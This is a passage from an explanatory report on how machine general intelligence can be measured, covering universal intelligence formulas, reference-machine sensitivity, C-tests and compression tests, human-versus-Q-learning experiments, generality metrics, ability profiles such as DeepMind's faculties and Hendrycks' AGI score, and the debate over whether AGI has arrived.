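The score depends only on results. A giant table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments, and Legg and Hutter accept this. They also ignore how much computation an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. But an agent that learns in fewer rounds does score higher, so the measure rewards efficient use of experience, which ARC-AGI-3 also tries to capture.

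### Two agents in two environments

Suppose there are only two environments. The first has a complexity of 3 bits and so a weight of 2^(−3), or 0.125. The second has a complexity of 5 bits and a weight of 0.03125. Agent A earns 0.5 in the first and 1.0 in the second, while agent B earns 0.9 and 0.1.

- Agent A: 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1.0 = 0.094
- Agent B: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 = 0.116

B has the higher score because it does better in the simpler environment. Now suppose the first environment has a complexity of 5 bits and the second a complexity of 3 bits.

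- Agent A: 0.03125 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.141
- Agent B: 0.03125 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.041

A now leads by a wide margin, although neither agent has changed. The ranking can reverse because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The program for chess is very short in a language with a built-in command for chess. Mathematicians call the choice of language the choice of a reference machine.

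For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs given a translator, so switching machines changes K by no more than the translator's length. A difference of 1,000 bits is trivial for a file of several million bits. But K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Two extra bits reduce the weight to a quarter, and ten reduce it to about a thousandth. In the example, changing K by two bits in each environment was enough to reverse the ranking.

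### How far can the choice of machine change the scores?

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proved that a reference machine can give half of the total weight to any chosen environment. On such a machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, and the program for any other environment must start with a long string of zeros. With eleven zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. If the chosen environment is chess, an agent that earns the full reward at chess scores at least 0.5, while one that earns nothing at chess scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

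*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one particular policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A reference machine can give this environment most of the weight. The favoured policy can be any that a computer could follow, so on some machine an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible. On another, AIXI, the best agent by the original definition, scores close to zero. Hutter had helped to write that definition, but he and Leike concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

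Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. This standard therefore cannot replace weights in comparing agents' intelligence.

Weighting environments equally does not help either. Hibbard studied a version with a finite number of environments, none of which returns to an earlier state. If all environments of the same size count equally, every agent gets the same score. For each environment that rewards a choice, another looks the same up to that point but does not reward it, so agents cannot learn from experience. A useful measure has to give more weight to environments in which past experience helps predict the future.

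### Replies to the objection

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine can change the ranking of agents. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected that switching between these would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents, which do well in many environments. They also thought that any natural choice of machine would rank their simple example agents in much the same way.

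This is a fair reply to the most extreme cases, since nobody would choose a machine with chess or idleness built in. Leike and Hutter themselves call their machines unnatural. But "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to define it by ranking machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but choosing the standard raises the same problem. The requirement also might not exclude much. One of Leike and Hutter's bad machines makes AIXI stick to a fixed policy as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward, and this machine needs only seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

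As a remedy, Hibbard proposed a less abstract test, with environments written in an ordinary programming language that includes numbers and arithmetic. The programs would have a minimum and a maximum length. The minimum stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score, and the arithmetic makes the environments more like the physical world, where similar actions tend to have similar effects. He also questioned whether simple environments should count most. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer simple answers, but the environments are the test's questions, and longer programs tend to produce harder ones.

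Hibbard's proposal seems the most promising of these replies. It makes assumptions about the world, but it does not make people the standard, since a robot or a dog has to deal with the same physics. Every test also needs weights, as the example of law and chemistry questions in MMLU showed. Testers who use a formal measure can at least state their weights exactly and check whether a ranking stays the same with another reasonable machine.

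### From a definition to a test

The other obstacle is that no program can calculate K for every string. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness, which also has a precise definition that nobody can apply in full. Statisticians check a sequence for many kinds of pattern and call it random if they find none, but they do not redefine randomness as passing those checks.

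A common substitute for K is a measure devised by Leonid Levin, which adds a penalty for running time:

Kt(x) = min [length of p + log₂(running time of p)]

The minimum is over all programs p that produce x. A program that runs for too long can no longer be the best, so a search for the minimum can stop.

Hernández-Orallo used Levin's measure in the late 1990s to construct C-tests, which ask for the missing letter in a sequence. Legg and Hutter give these examples:

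| Sequence | Answer | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j, _ | m | 9 |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ | g | 12 |
| c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, _ | d | 14 |

The first sequence moves forward three letters at a time. The second alternates between a series that goes backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e, g). Each question has one explanation much simpler than any other, so its answer depends less on the reference machine.

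C-test questions look like those in an IQ test, but their difficulty is calculated rather than based on people's results. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) argues that tests for every kind of test-taker should rest on computation in this way. C-tests still share a weakness with IQ tests, since a short program written for letter sequences can do well on them. The tests are also passive, because nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next.

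Legg and Hutter suggested an interactive test that would generate random programs, use each one as an environment, and combine the agent's results. Legg and Joel Veness later published an approximation of the universal measure. Its symmetrical weighting gives an agent that acts at random a score of one half.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an "anytime" test, which the tester can stop at any point and still get an estimate. The test takes speed into account and adjusts the complexity of the environments to how well the agent is doing. A random agent must earn zero reward on average, and no action may leave an agent in a situation where its later choices don't affect its reward. The second requirement excludes the environments in Leike and Hutter's proofs, where one wrong move ends all reward.

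### People and Q-learning on the same test

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the anytime test to 20 people and a computer program. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers at a university, aged 20 to 50. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each situation and updates it after every reward.

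Each environment was a set of cells connected by actions, like rooms with one-way doors. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. They left behind rewards ranging from −1 to 1, positive for Good and negative for Evil. To do well, the player had to find out which character was Good, work out its route and follow it.

Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells each. Players had 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest, for a total of 350 across all seven. The researchers generated 20 different tests and gave each to one person and to the program.

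The researchers designed the two interfaces to be equivalent. The program received a description of what each cell contained. People saw coloured squares, with abstract symbols for the characters, because a meaningful symbol, such as a skull and crossbones for Evil, would have given them a hint. Arrows in green and red circles showed positive and negative rewards, so that people would not lose time working out what a reward was.

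People earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259. The difference was not significant (p = 0.506), and neither was the effect of the number of cells. Both did worse when the routes of Good and Evil were harder to compress, with a correlation of −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning.

The experiment had too few participants to show that people and the program performed equally well. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for the program. The researchers had also tuned two of the program's settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 practice sessions. People, however, could carry over what they learned from one environment to the next.

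### Why did such a simple program match people?

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the test was not general enough, and they did not conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. People and Q-learning had the same rules and equivalent interfaces, and the researchers saw no bias against people. But a test can be fair to everyone and still leave out most of what it is meant to measure, which is the problem of construct underrepresentation described at the start of the report.

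Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the choice of environments explained the result. Weighting environments by simplicity makes simple patterns very common, and even the complex environments in this test offered little to understand. Their longer, more irregular routes only gave the player more to memorise. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, there was nobody to cooperate with, and little that a player learned in one environment was useful in another. The researchers wanted future tests to give more weight to environments that react, involve other agents and let players build on what they have learned.

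The full universal measure may have a similar problem. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^(−30), and one with tools, language and other people would presumably take far more bits. Long programs are very numerous, which partly makes up for their tiny weights. But Hibbard points out that a finite number of environments determines nearly all of an agent's score, whatever the reference machine.

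One could object that the researchers rejected their own result because people did not score highest. That would make humans the standard again in a test meant to do without them. Legg and Hutter had considered that people might not score very highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The experiment may have confirmed this.

The researchers' interpretation is more convincing, but the best argument for it does not assume that humans are superior. The same program, with the same kind of table, would be almost useless in a conversation or a chess game, where nearly every situation is new, while the participants could do both. The test scores therefore failed to predict how the two would compare on other tasks, and such a failure would be a reason to doubt any test of general ability. However, this argument still requires someone to choose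 the other tasks.

### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed measuring how evenly an agent's success is distributed, separately from how much success it has. They call an agent fully general if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

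The method starts from a measure of difficulty, h. The share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves is ψ(h), which usually falls as h rises. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second quantity, M, gives more weight to success on difficult problems:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

The spread of the agent's success is then

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and its generality is 1/S. The spread is zero when the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, which makes its generality infinite.

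Suppose a test's problems are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. The three agents in this table would each solve half of them, so their average scores would be the same.

| Problems the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| None up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

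The first agent is the easiest to predict, because if it can solve one problem, it can solve every easier one. The third agent is like a program that proves difficult theorems but cannot add two numbers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that an agent with limited resources should usually cover the easy problems first, since they take fewer resources to solve.

This method does not need a population of test-takers. If difficulty is calculated from the problems themselves, an agent's generality does not depend on which other agents exist. This matters for machines because anyone can change a population of programs by copying one a thousand times.

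Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to the C-test results of 48 people and 12 computer programs, with Levin's measure as the difficulty. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult sequences with such steps and failed on easy ones without them. People had an average generality of 0.45 on a version of the scale that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means success does not depend on difficulty. So a measure of difficulty calculated without human data was a fair guide to which sequences people would find hard.

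The team also reanalysed the experiment with Good and Evil. People and Q-learning had similar capability, but Q-learning had higher generality. This means only that its successes were more concentrated on the simpler patterns, within one kind of environment. An agent that can solve just one kind of puzzle may get a perfect generality score on a test that contains only that kind. The metric can be used to detect uneven performance within a test, but it doesn't correct for a test that is too narrow.

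The results also depend on how difficulty is measured, much as universal intelligence scores depend on the choice of reference machine. The researchers compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species from the sizes of their petals and sepals. Under one measure of difficulty, more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32 between capability and generality. Under another, the correlation was 0.11, and a different program was the most general.

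### Compression tests for language models

Kolmogorov complexity also suggests testing language models by how well they compress data. A system that predicts data well can compress it, because it needs to store only what it could not predict. With a suitable code, the number of bits a word takes up roughly equals its surprisal, the measure used in the reading studies.

Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a replacement for the Turing test in 1999. According to Legg and Hutter, the best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people's ability to guess the next letter corresponded to about 1 bit. The Hutter Prize later rewarded programs for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. These tests are easy to score, but they still depend on human standards because people wrote the text. Legg and Hutter note that a young child knows a good deal about how to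 act in the world, but little of that knowledge would help compress an encyclopedia.

In other tests, a model must write a short program that produces some given data. The KoLMogorov Test, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2025, uses text, audio, DNA and artificial sequences. GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B did poorly, but both models are now well out of date.

In 2026, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, reported results for more recent models. They gave each model 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each sequence. They sorted the correct answers into three types. The worst type simply repeats the sequence, a slightly better one lists the positions of the ones, and the best expresses the sequence in some other way. The score is

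φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of answers that are correct and of the best type, ρ₂ the share that list positions, and ρ₃ the share that repeat the sequence. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the formulas are simpler relative to the sequences. A model that only repeats the sequences cannot score more than 0.01.

| System | Best type | Lists positions | Repeats sequence | Wrong | Score |
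|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models cannot find the rule behind a sequence, and that newer versions are often worse at it. They recommend combining language models with symbolic methods like their own, which searches through a very large set of small programs. Their method gets a perfect score of 1 in the paper's table, which they say it achieves by design.

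The scores are hard to interpret as a measure of intelligence. A model that copies every sequence scores 0.008, while one that looks for a real formula each time and never quite finds one scores 0. GPT-5.2 could surely have copied a short string of digits, so its zero presumably reflects what it attempted as well as what it can do. Copying can also be the right answer, because a sequence without a strong pattern may have no useful formula. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, whatever the language.

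The reference machine matters here too. The researchers estimate complexity with the same method they recommend for finding formulas, so a model has to compress well by that method's standards. It would be useful to know whether a different estimate would rank the models the same way.

The models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers than on binary sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memory, because well-known sequences appear in the training data, and they based the main ranking on binary sequences alone. Memory is a plausible explanation, but models might also find rules more easily in whole numbers. Testing them on new whole-number sequences that follow unfamiliar rules could help distinguish the two explanations.

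King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), which announced an earlier version of the work, reported that leading language models were still far from AGI. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues did not give people the same test and do not necessarily expect them to do well on it. They argue that people could in principle solve the problems with unlimited time. But if most people would also score close to zero in practice, a score of zero cannot show that a model is less general than people.

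The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with results from other tests of rule-finding. GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of almost all the secret games in ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning. Both models are newer than any OpenAI model in the SuperARC results.

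## Can a profile of human abilities serve as a scale for non-human systems?

A profile of human abilities covers much more than the narrow kinds of problem in the previous section's formal tests, but unlike those tests it relies on a human standard. A system is scored separately on abilities such as memory, reasoning and perception, and each score is compared with people's. This can show which human abilities a system lacks, however the system works. A profile is less useful for systems that have passed human level or can do things people cannot. Good scores on every ability also do not by themselves show that a system will cope with other tasks.

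### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In 2023, Google DeepMind presented Levels of AGI, a framework that defined stages of progress toward general intelligence and treated capability and generality as separate requirements. The March 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues adds a way to measure that progress. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. The eight basic ones are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

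To build a profile, the tester first gives the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret and come in several formats, and an independent organisation should check them. Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, the tester works out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

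These rules guard against several problems described earlier, including contamination and unfair formats. Tools are harder to deal with, because a question about history tests a system's memory only if the system cannot look up the answer. Burnell and colleagues still want to test whole systems with their built-in tools, because companies often keep the parts secret and testing the bare model would reveal little about the product. They accept that the same model will then count as more intelligent with a better harness, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

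Burnell and colleagues use invented systems for their sample profiles. They say that good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Matching the median person

Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the human sample, which is true of each faculty separately but not of the whole profile. Someone who is weak in one faculty may be strong in another. If people's scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would match or beat only one person in eleven on all ten at once. About 90% of people would themselves fail this standard, because they would fall below the median on at least one faculty.

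If a system scores at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, at most 1% of people can beat it on any given faculty, so at least 90% cannot beat it on any of them.

Burnell and colleagues hold that a system behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They also expect some of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines, and machines to have processes that people lack. These views are compatible only if each faculty describes a result that any general system needs. Most do, but forgetting, which the framework lists under memory, may be an exception. Forgetting clears out old information, which helps a brain store and find things efficiently. A machine that could keep everything and always find the latest version might not need to forget. In that case, a low score on forgetting would show a difference from people rather than a weakness. Burnell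 and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how each faculty affects practical work.

### An AGI score of 57%

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on a similar list of abilities. Their ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores correlate across people. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100.

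| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks for each domain but provide no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, so two graders may reach different totals for the same system.

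Hendrycks and colleagues give scores for only these two models on the project's website. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 scores. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so 57% is a poor estimate of what current systems would score.

The choice of human theory affects the total. Hendrycks and colleagues started from a version of the theory that also includes six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, but they left these out because they wanted to measure only the mind. Three of the ten domains they kept concern memory. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as a single faculty because they think the divisions between human memory systems may not apply to machines. If the three memory domains counted as one, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 65%, while GPT-4's would rise only from 27% to 29%.

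Hendrycks and colleagues also care more than Burnell and colleagues about how a system gets its results. A model without long-term memory can keep a whole project in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and a model with unreliable recall can search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses. They also object on practical grounds that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that take days or weeks. Testers can check for such failures by setting tasks of that length. If a system can keep track of a month-long project by taking good notes, its memory is good enough for that project.

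### Adding up the domains

A total score can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could have an AGI score of 90% and still be unable to store any new memories, so they recommend reporting the profile along with the total.

Another option is to combine the scores in a way that penalises weaknesses more heavily. For scores x₁ to x₁₀, the ordinary average and the geometric mean are

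average = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

A single zero makes the product zero. The table shows how a system's overall score changes if it has 100% in nine domains and improves in the tenth.

| Score in the tenth domain | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |

A missing ability barely lowers the average, but the geometric mean is too sensitive to the first sign of that ability. If a system scores 100% in nine domains, improving from 0% to 1% in the tenth raises its geometric mean by 63 points. The difference between 0% and 1% may be a matter of rounding, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models' memory storage as "near 0%". GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a geometric mean of zero, which hides all the progress between them. If GPT-5 had scored 1% in memory storage,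 its geometric mean would have been about 39%.

The geometric mean also gives strange results for people. A blind person with perfect scores in the other nine domains would score zero overall, despite clearly having general intelligence. The arithmetic mean seems more sensible here, though zero would be the right score if it were meant to predict performance in a job inspecting photographs.

No formula for combining domain scores can be correct for every purpose, because the purpose determines whether a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. Aguilera Briones credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their domains from a theory they cannot adjust to suit their conclusion, but points out that they still had to choose the weights and how to combine the scores. Testers can at least say in advance which weaknesses would rule a system out, and report those separately.

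### Abilities that no person has

Suppose two robots have the same scores in all ten domains, but one can also map a dark building with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The robots get the same total because no domain covers lidar. In a percentile system, there are no human scores to compare this ability with. Burnell and colleagues give lidar as an example of an ability that machines already have and people lack, and they leave the inclusion of such abilities to later versions of the framework.

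Burnell and colleagues include one ability that people lack, which is receiving text directly. Language models can do this, whereas people have to see the text, hear it or feel it in braille. Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Lidar could be tested in the same way, by measuring performance on a task it is used for. For example, people and robots could both try to find their way around a dark building while the tester records how often they bump into things.

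This solution still puts a ceiling on scores. GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics, which here runs from arithmetic to calculus. A later model that proved important new theorems would also get 10. GPT-4 got the full point for reading speed, and a model that read a thousand times faster would get no more. Percentiles have the same limit, because two systems that outperform everyone in the sample are tied even if one is far better. To avoid this, testers could report the original measurements, such as the time taken or the hardest problem solved, alongside the percentiles.

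### Do good scores add up to generality?

Even a system with high scores in every domain has succeeded only on the tasks in the test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, examines what else a tester has to show before calling it generally capable. Three questions arise:

- Do the scores share a scale? Five extra points in law may not represent the same improvement as five extra points in mathematics.
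- Can a strength offset a weakness? This is the choice between the average and the geometric mean.
- Does the result extend to tasks outside the test? Reynolds calls this projectibility.

The third question comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This supports the claim that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well with the claim that all emeralds are "grue", which means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The two claims lead to different predictions about the next emerald examined after that date.

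A model that passes tests in law, mathematics and coding may be generally capable, or it may only be good at short questions in a familiar format that come with all the information needed. Testing more subjects in the same format would not help to decide between these explanations, but a long task with missing information would.

Reynolds also argues that two well-supported conclusions may not justify a third that combines them. One study may show that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers catch most errors in a certain kind of memo. These findings don't establish that the model's memos will be safe after review, because the second study may have covered different errors, lawyers or software. In one case, companies advertised that the design of their legal research tools prevented hallucinations. Researchers later found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17%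 of queries.

An invented example in the paper shows how narrow a conclusion may have to be. A law firm tests an AI assistant on 200 requests about clauses for ending a contract and 200 about reasonable notice of dismissal. Lawyers review the resulting memos and find serious defects in 1 about contract clauses and 18 about reasonable notice. Both topics are employment law, so a single employment law score would hide the difference.

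This argument does not show that current models lack general intelligence. Reynolds allows evidence to accumulate across studies, as long as each new study starts from the tasks that the last one reached. This is a response to critics who might say the argument sets an impossible standard because no finite test can cover every task. The general factor that Krakauer and others found across models cannot yet replace such studies, because it may weaken as developers change their methods.

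### Rating tasks by what they demand

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to predict which new tasks a model will succeed at. Before rating the model, they rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge.

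The remaining two cover things that make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it requires. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other is volume. Getting ten simple sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require better arithmetic.

The team had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written descriptions of each level, and five of the researchers checked a sample. The team then tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has an even chance of success, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher.

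The ratings help explain why studies disagree about whether language models can reason. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 90.5% of the questions in GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, but only 13.3% in OlymMATH Hard, which contains competition problems. Its quantitative reasoning ability was about 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while the competition problems require about level 4 or 5. The model can therefore reason up to a certain level, and researchers who choose different benchmarks will get opposite answers about whether it can reason.

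The ratings also showed that most benchmarks isolate abilities poorly. None of the 20 benchmarks both covered a good range of levels on the abilities it was supposed to test and made only low demands on other abilities. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but it mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a patient's notes.

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program that uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. They tested each program on pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, by checking whether the program had given the first a higher chance. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The programs were right 84% of the time for questions from familiar tasks, 81% for tasks left out of their training and 75% for entirely new benchmarks.

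A fine-tuned language model that predicted success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 79% on new ones. A model's average score can't predict which questions the model will get right, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

This is the kind of evidence Reynolds asks for, since the researchers held back whole tasks and benchmarks and measured how well the predictions carried over to them. The fall from 84% to 75% suggests that the predictions become less reliable as the questions become less familiar. All the questions were text with a definite right answer, so the study gives little evidence of how well the method would work for a robot or a month-long project.

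### How far do the demand scales depend on people?

Zhou and colleagues kept two scales separate if a task could require a lot of one ability and little of the other, rather than assuming that abilities group together in machines as they do in people. The scales have no upper limit, and adding a new model or a new group of people to the study would not change the scores of the models already in it.

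The levels are based on people, however. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The researchers noticed from education statistics that about one person in 10^(L−1) could answer a question at level L, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They then used this as a rule of thumb for the other scales, so that a level would mean the same thing on each.

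*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tested the rule by using language models to estimate how many people in the world could answer each question. On the comprehension scale, the estimated success rate hardly fell as the level rose, while elsewhere it fell far more than tenfold from level 2 to level 3. If these estimates are right, level 4 on one scale is not yet comparable to level 4 on another.

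The rule also stops working at level 11. It would require one person in ten billion to succeed, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. Higher levels would need another basis, perhaps one of the formal measures of difficulty from the previous section.

A task can also be hard for people and easy for machines. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, so the rule would give this task a high level, but any calculator can do it. The scales worked for the 15 language models because those models tended to fail more often on questions with higher demands. Testers would have to check whether this also holds for a theorem prover before using the scales to predict its results.

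The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues say the collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above. Measuring today's best models would require many more questions at those levels.

### The argument that AGI has already arrived

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from their profiles that AGI was still some way off. Four months later, in February 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that it was already here. Their starting point is similar. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

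They differ in how they treat gaps. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues look for breadth across several fields and depth within them, but don't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no individual has either. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as a gold medal in an academic olympiad; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that leading models have reached the first two, and point out that hardly any people reach the third.

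Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as sufficient evidence of intelligence, because we judge other people by talking to them and watching them solve problems, without looking inside their heads. For each objection to machine intelligence, they ask whether we would apply the same standard to a person or an alien. They reject the claim that intelligence requires a body, because we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Other critics object that models need far more examples than a child does. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year.

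The radio example is persuasive, but the chess example is weaker. The chess example shows only that slow learning does not diminish a skill once someone has it. But general intelligence also includes learning new skills, and a system that needs ten years to learn a job cannot do the job in the meantime.

### The published replies

In the letter *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and models. We do not fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, but we know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do without invoking intelligence, and that evidence of AGI would have to be behaviour it could not explain. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), another letter to *Nature*, raises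 the concern that tests of behaviour may reward pattern matching.

If scientists ever fully explained the brain, Vannacci's standard would wrongly imply that people were no longer intelligent, because human behaviour would then have a sufficient explanation too. The description "predicts the next piece of text" also leaves out how a model arrives at a correct proof. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

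The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a stronger case in a comment on the Daily Nous article, arguing that intelligence must involve more than behaviour because a gigantic table of ready-made replies could behave like an intelligent person without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter were willing to call such a table intelligent, and it is hard to see how an experiment could settle the disagreement.

Maudlin's other point is that knowing where a machine's answers come from should change how much we infer from them. A glance is enough to recognise a piece of fruit in a shop, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. This seems right, as the Perl program that took IQ tests shows, and it does not depend on the table. But the remedy is more testing on unfamiliar tasks, and if a model kept passing such tests, there would eventually be no reason for doubt.

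Daniel Story, another commenter, argues that Chen and colleagues remove human bias inconsistently. They define general intelligence by what people can do, which includes controlling their bodies. Yet when critics say a body is required, they call that requirement anthropocentric. Story thinks an alien communicating by radio might be intelligent without having general intelligence in their sense. The word "almost" in their definition allows some exceptions, but they still need a reason for leaving out movement and keeping mathematics. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticizes them for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

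*Six misconceptions about large language models* objects to a different step, which is treating success at many tasks as a sign of agency. It recommends asking which tasks a model can do reliably and what kind of agency it has. Chen and colleagues avoid at least part of this mistake, because they accept that current models do not set their own goals. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

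Chen and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a model that cannot store new memories to a person with amnesia, and subtract 10 points from its score. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, makes the same comparison but argues that people with such conditions can still be generally intelligent. Someone with severe amnesia may reason well, as Chen and colleagues would emphasise, but be unable to do a job that depends on remembering the previous day.

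## Can progress be measured by finished work alone?

Finished work is a good measure of what systems can already do, even if they work nothing like people. A system with amnesia gets credit for any job it does, and testers don't have to decide whether it is intelligent. Finished work is a weaker measure of general intelligence, because testers have to choose which work to count, and they mostly choose existing human jobs whose results are easy to judge. Success at those jobs may not carry over to new ones.

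### The employment test and the coffee test

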